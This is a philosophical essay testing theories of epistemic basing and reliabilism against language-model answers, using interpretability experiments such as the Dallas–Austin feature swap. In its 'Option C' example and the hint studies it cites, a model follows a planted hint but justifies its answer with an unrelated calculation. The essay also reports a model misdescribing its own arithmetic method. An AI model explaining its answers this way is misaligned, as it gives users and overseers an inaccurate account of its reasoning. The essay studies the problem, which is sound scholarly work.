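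The two papers' positions on responsibility are closer than they seem. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), Fischer and Ravizza also have an "ownership condition", which requires agents to understand and accept the mechanisms by which they make moral decisions. Sekatskaya doesn't claim that current models meet every condition for free agency. She expects only more advanced systems to have a character that remains stable over time. One could therefore agree with her that models respond to reasons and with Keshet that they aren't morally responsible.

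Even if a model is weakly responsive to reasons, a particular answer may not be based on one. Suppose a model picks option C because it is listed first, but would have picked B if the question had contained a decisive argument for B. The model can respond to a reason, but its actual answer was not based on one. Fischer and Ravizza's test applies to the mechanism that produced the action, so this example shows weak responsiveness only if the same mechanism would have produced B. The same weights would be at work in both cases, but neither Sekatskaya nor Keshet says how to tell one mechanism in a language model from another.

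## Three model answers tested against the accounts of basing

Even if a model can respond to reasons, it may not have based a particular answer on one. To find out, one has to apply the accounts of basing to single answers. Three kinds of answer are especially useful:

- **Paris.** A user asks for the capital of France, and the model answers at once.
- **Austin.** The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is".
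- **Option C.** A user asks a multiple-choice question and mentions that a professor favours C. The model answers C and defends it with a calculation, without mentioning the professor.

Only beliefs, or states like them, can stand in the basing relation, so the test assumes that the model has such states and that each answer expresses one. It does not assume that the model is conscious. Andrew Moon, however, argues in a chapter summarised by Bondy and Carter that a belief can be based on evidence only if there is something it is like to be in the mental state associated with that evidence. If he is right and models feel nothing, none of these answers is based on evidence, whatever the experiments show.

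The third example needs some invented detail, because experiments with planted hints do not establish how a hint affects the answer. Suppose the model answers B without the remark about the professor and C with it. It returns to B if the user adds that the professor has withdrawn her opinion, but it still answers C if someone alters the calculation.

The first three rows of the table are McCain's conditions. The cognitive trait comes from Turri, the internal cause from Korcz, the meta-belief from Tolliver, and the meta-belief that makes a reason effective from Ye. The last row is the dispositional test. These philosophers wrote their definitions for people, so none of the verdicts is theirs. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on the invented details and not on an experiment alone.

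| Condition | Paris, from the training texts | Austin, from Dallas's being in Texas | C, from the professor's opinion | C, from the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | not met | met | met* | not met* |
| Actual cause | met | met | met* | not met* |
| Enough without other causes | not met | untested | untested | not met* |
| Cognitive trait | not met | met | met* | not met* |
| Internal cause | not met | untested | untested | not met* |
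| Meta-belief | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Meta-belief that makes the reason effective | not met | untested | untested | not met* |
| Disposition to revise | not met | met | met* | not met* |

### Austin and McCain's three conditions

Someone who worked out that the answer is Austin would rely on the premises that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. McCain's first condition requires each premise to be a direct cause of the conclusion, so that changing the premise would change the conclusion even if every other relevant factor stayed fixed. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's Texas features with California features, the answer changed to Sacramento although the prompt stayed the same. This is evidence that the first premise meets the condition.

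How strongly it does so depends on which factors are relevant. The researchers found features, which they label "say Austin", between the Texas features and the written word. If the "say Austin" features were held fixed, changing the Texas features would not change the word, so Flowerree could object, as in the human case, that evidence is never a direct cause. But a readiness to write "Austin" seems more like a person's intention to say a word, which comes after the belief that the word expresses. In the simpler wording of Syndicate's introduction to McCain's book, evidence causes a belief directly if it does not act through an evidentially irrelevant mental state. No such state seems to come between the Texas features and the model's judgement about Austin.

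The swap did not change the second premise, that Austin is the capital of Texas. If the model believes this, the belief is in its weights, and the researchers changed only its activations. An experimenter could alter the weights so that the model took Houston to be the capital, then see whether it completed the sentence about Dallas with "Houston". Without a test like this, the evidence supports the first condition for only one of the two premises.

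The second condition is that the reason must be an actual cause, so that changing it from its actual value would change the belief. The California result alone may not show this, because the California features might have been strong enough to produce "Sacramento" even if the Texas features had no effect on the original answer. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed groups of features without adding others. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features were largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model wrote something that wasn't a capital. We would expect these effects if the model had taken both steps.

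McCain's third condition is that the reasons would be enough even without any other direct cause. Another possible cause here is the learned link directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakens both this link and the Texas features, so it cannot show what the Texas features would do without the link. The experimenter would have to suppress the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their normal strength. If the model still wrote "Austin", the answer would meet the condition.

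If it didn't, Texas might still be part of the basis. McCain also gives a general definition of basing that has only the first two conditions and applies to any cause of a belief, whether or not it is a good reason. He adds the third to settle whether a person's good reasons contribute enough for her belief to be justified. Turri suggests in a footnote that basing might come in degrees, depending on how central a reason is among a belief's causes. If so, it would be worth measuring how much of the score for "Austin" comes through Texas and how much through the direct link.

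### Habits, internal causes and revision in a model

By a cognitive trait, Turri means a habit of forming beliefs. In a model, such a habit could be a stable way of getting from one kind of representation to another across many questions. Lindsey and colleagues found the same pattern in a sentence about Oakland, with California and Sacramento in place of Texas and Austin. They could also swap in places that are not American states, though this sometimes required stronger activations, perhaps because such places fit the mechanism less naturally. The two-step route therefore looks like a habit rather than an accident.

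Turri's account is the easiest to extend to machines, because he treats agents as a special kind of system and uses a coffee machine to explain deviance. If the machine malfunctions and starts a fire that happens to boil the water, it may produce a perfect pot of coffee. We would not credit the machine with the coffee, because the coffee does not manifest the features that normally enable the machine to make it. The step through Texas, by contrast, seems to be part of how the model normally answers such questions.

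But the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" may also meet Turri's condition. A tendency to believe "Austin" on reading "Dallas" and "capital" is a habit of forming beliefs, and Turri counts bad habits too. On his account, a mere association would then be enough to establish basing.

Korcz's condition, that every link in the chain must be a belief, an experience or an inference, is harder to apply. No outside event can come between the layers of a model, so the chain stays inside it, but the links still may not be beliefs, experiences or inferences. Calling the step from Texas to Austin an inference would assume what the test is supposed to find out. A chain of thought raises a further problem because the causal chain leaves the model at every token, when the software adds the token to the text and feeds the text back in. Taken strictly, Korcz's condition would also exclude beliefs that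 a person reaches by doing sums on paper. To allow them, he would have to count writing and rereading as part of thinking.

Ye requires a belief that Dallas's being in Texas supports the answer, and this belief must explain why that reason causes the answer. Some states in a model control how it uses another representation. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes an experiment with the words "the opposite of small is". When the researchers replaced the representation of "antonym" with one of "synonym", the model answered "little" instead of "large". This changed what the model did with its representation of "small" without changing the representation itself. But a representation of the task is not a belief about support, since someone who gives the opposite of "small" does not treat "small" as evidence for "large".

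On a dispositional account, the model must be disposed to give up its answer if it loses the reason. The swap is one way of losing it, since the model no longer represented Dallas as being in Texas and no longer answered Austin. People more often lose a reason by learning that it is false. To test this, a user could reply that he meant Dallas, Georgia, and see whether the model changed its answer to Atlanta. That would look more like ordinary revision, but it would be harder to interpret, because the correction adds new text to the context and the model might simply answer the new question without revising any earlier judgement.

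### One answer with two possible bases

The causal accounts suggest that C is based on the professor's opinion, because that opinion changed the answer and the calculation did not. Under McCain's general definition, C could be based on her opinion even if her opinion were a poor reason. The result also fits Turri's account, since he lists trusting what others say as a cognitive trait. The models in Young's experiment switched to the professor's answer in about a third of runs, so the tendency isn't limited to one question.

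On a meta-belief account, the basis may be the calculation instead. Tolliver requires, roughly, that the model believe the calculation and take it to be evidence for C. On Kieran Setiya's simpler version, as Bondy and Carter report it, someone believes p on the ground that q if she believes p and believes that q is evidence for p. Neither definition depends on what produced the belief. If the model judges that the calculation supports C and that the professor's opinion is irrelevant, the calculation is the basis and the opinion is not, which is the reverse of the result on a causal account.

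McCain discusses an example of Jonathan Kvanvig's that is meant to support verdicts of this kind. Jim is running for Congress for irrational reasons, but he gives other people respectable ones. He then realises that the respectable reasons are good ones but do not move him at all, and he resolves to continue his campaign despite his bad motives. Kvanvig thinks that Jim is now justifiably running for Congress. McCain replies that Jim has gained reasons on which he *could* base his campaign, but has not yet based it on them.

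The model that answers C is like Jim before he understood his motives. If it wrote that the professor's remark had swayed it but that the calculation supported C anyway, it would be more like Jim afterwards. On McCain's account, the calculation would still not be the basis for its answer.

Swain's counterfactual account could also count the calculation as a basis for C, if the calculation would have produced C had the remark not done so and the model still answered C. Turri objects to such accounts with a baseball example. Curt Schilling pitches brilliantly and the Red Sox win. Pedro Martinez would have pitched and won if Schilling hadn't pitched, but he spends the game in the clubhouse and makes no difference to the victory. The calculation makes no difference to C either, and pointing out a mistake in it would not change the model's answer.

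Real hints may affect answers less directly than the invented one. In McCain's example, Sally's reasons for a belief make her think about butterflies, and this thought causes the belief. She does not base the belief on her reasons, because they are not its direct cause. Similarly, a remark about a professor would not be the basis for answering C if it made C more likely only by putting that letter in the context.

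A hint might also work as a bias. Flowerree describes Chet, an employer who correctly judges that a job applicant called Trayvon has a poor file, but would have judged the same file differently if the name had suggested that the applicant was white. Chet is unaware of his racism, which affects how he interprets the evidence but is not one of his premises. A professor's remark might similarly affect how a model weighs the facts in a question without being one of the facts it reasons from. Comparing the model's answers with and without the remark would show that the remark had an influence, but not whether it worked as a bias or as a premise.

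### Does writing "this shows" amount to a meta-belief?

On a meta-belief account, C is based on the calculation only if the model judges that the calculation supports C. The sentence "this shows that the answer is C" doesn't establish that the model judges this, since a barrister can say something similar to a jury without believing it. The model may also have learned from its training text to end calculations with such sentences, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently learned to say that it carried the one when it had added by a different method.

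Even if the model has belief-like states, the sentence may not express a meta-belief, because the model could have beliefs about the question and none about what supports what. If the sentence does express a meta-belief, the model should also treat the calculation as support in other ways, by withdrawing the sentence when someone shows it an error and accepting the same kind of calculation when the result favours B. If it wrote "this shows" after any calculation, in favour of whichever option the professor preferred, there would be little reason to think it was judging the calculation.

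Even if the sentence expressed a genuine meta-belief, as Tolliver requires, the model would not satisfy Boghossian's taking condition. He requires a reasoner to draw her conclusion *because* she takes her premises to support it, and the model would have answered C whatever the result of the calculation.

The timing of the sentence also matters. Ye allows a belief about support to arise after the reasoning has started, but requires it to be in place before the causal chain is complete. A judgement that the model makes in its chain of thought, before the final answer, could still help to produce that answer, but one that first arises afterwards comes too late.

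An experimenter could test for such an effect by keeping the calculation and changing only "this shows that the answer is C" to "this does not show that the answer is C". Both sentences contain the letter C, so its presence could not explain a difference in the final answer. If the answer did change, the experimenter could replace the calculation with irrelevant text and see whether "this shows" had the same effect. If it did, the sentence would be working as a simple instruction to answer C. If it had that effect only after a relevant calculation, that would be better evidence of a judgement about support.

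### Paris and forgotten evidence

The answer about Dallas also depends on the model recalling that Austin is the capital of Texas. An example from Flowerree shows why this matters. Lightning strikes Ann, and as a result a lottery ticket appears at her feet. She comes to believe that there is a ticket at her feet and that, if there is, the lottery is rigged in her favour. She infers that it is rigged. Her inference is valid, but her conclusion isn't justified, because she had no good support for the conditional belief. Similarly, a model could combine recalled facts correctly and still lack a justified conclusion if it had no justification for those facts.

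When a model recalls a fact without writing out any reasoning, it probably does not review the evidence. More likely, it has absorbed what many texts say, and later training has taught it to favour the kinds of source that lead to true answers. It can say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without having checked the proof, as most people do. If asked, it might then describe some of the evidence, but that description would not explain why it gave its answer.

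The Dallas experiment and the later experiments on newer Claude models show that a model can also combine facts internally before it writes anything. But naming the capital of France does not require combining facts, so those experiments give no reason to think that the model infers "Paris" from evidence.

A comparable human case is someone who knows that tigers are native to Asia but has forgotten how she learned it. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her belief is still based on the forgotten source. If so, the model's answer might likewise be based on its training texts. On McCain's account, the training texts are like the short circuit that caused a fire by producing a spark. They made a difference to the answer, since a model trained on texts that all named Lyon as the capital would presumably answer "Lyon". But they now affect the answer only through the weights,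 so they are an actual cause, though not a direct one.

The comparison is also imperfect because a person who has forgotten her evidence once had it. She may have read about tigers in a book and believed what she read because she trusted the book. Training on a book about France makes "Paris" more probable after "The capital of France is", but the model need not have judged the book trustworthy or concluded anything from it.

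The training texts fail Turri's condition because an untrained model has no habit of trusting texts, so the first texts cannot have had their effect through one. They helped to form the model's habits, as a child's upbringing helps to form her habit of trusting people. Texts seen late in training may come closer to meeting the condition, if the model already represents the difference between an encyclopedia and a novel and this affects how the algorithm changes the weights. Even then, we would need a further argument to show that the weight change was the model's own response to evidence.

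Perhaps something else now sustains the answer, as Korcz thought a feeling of being sure might sustain the belief about tigers. Lindsey and colleagues report signs of simple circuits that track the extent of a model's knowledge, which might be a counterpart of that feeling. Such a circuit would explain why the model answers at all, but not why it answers "Paris" instead of "Lyon".

The model may also believe that reference books agree about Paris. On Tolliver's account, that agreement could be the basis for its answer if the model took it to be evidence, even if the belief about reference books had no effect on the answer. *Epistemic conservatism* holds that having a belief gives some positive standing to what one believes, which would make such evidence unnecessary. But a belief can hardly cause itself, so a causal theorist still has to say what the belief is based on. Bondy and Carter report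 that McCain has tried to reconcile conservatism with the causal theory.

### Reliability without reasons

The model's answer may not need a basis to be justified. According to Goldman's reliabilism, the model's belief about Paris could be justified even though no present reason supports it, provided the model has beliefs and its recall is reliable.

Whether recall is reliable depends on how one describes the process. A model will nearly always be right when it recalls the capitals of large countries, but less often when it answers factual questions of any kind from memory, including questions about minor battles and obscure articles. The answer "Paris" is an example of both processes. Reliabilists face the same difficulty with human memory, but looking inside a model might help. If researchers found that the model recalls well-known facts by one mechanism and guesses by another, they could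 measure the reliability of each.

A model's reliability also depends on the text it was trained on. If it repeats what most texts say, it will be right about capitals and wrong about popular myths that its later training has not corrected. This doesn't make "Paris" unjustified, because people who learn from others have the same weakness. Claude readily repeated false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, but it was answering from a document, so the result doesn't show that its recall is unreliable.

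Some reliabilists would still require evidence. Ye notes that in Juan Comesaña's evidential reliabilism, the relevant process is forming a belief on the basis of one's evidence, so an answer based on no evidence cannot be justified this way. Flowerree suggests instead that a reliabilist could keep McCain's use of interventions but count a belief as well based if a reliable mechanism directly causes it. On this proposal, the model's belief about Paris could be well based without being based on a reason.

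However, Goldman's view does not distinguish the two routes to "Austin". The learned link from "Dallas" and the step through Texas both produce the correct answer, and both might be reliable for large American cities. A reliabilist could therefore count the answer as justified whichever route produced it, but only the step through Texas uses the fact that Dallas is in Texas as a reason.
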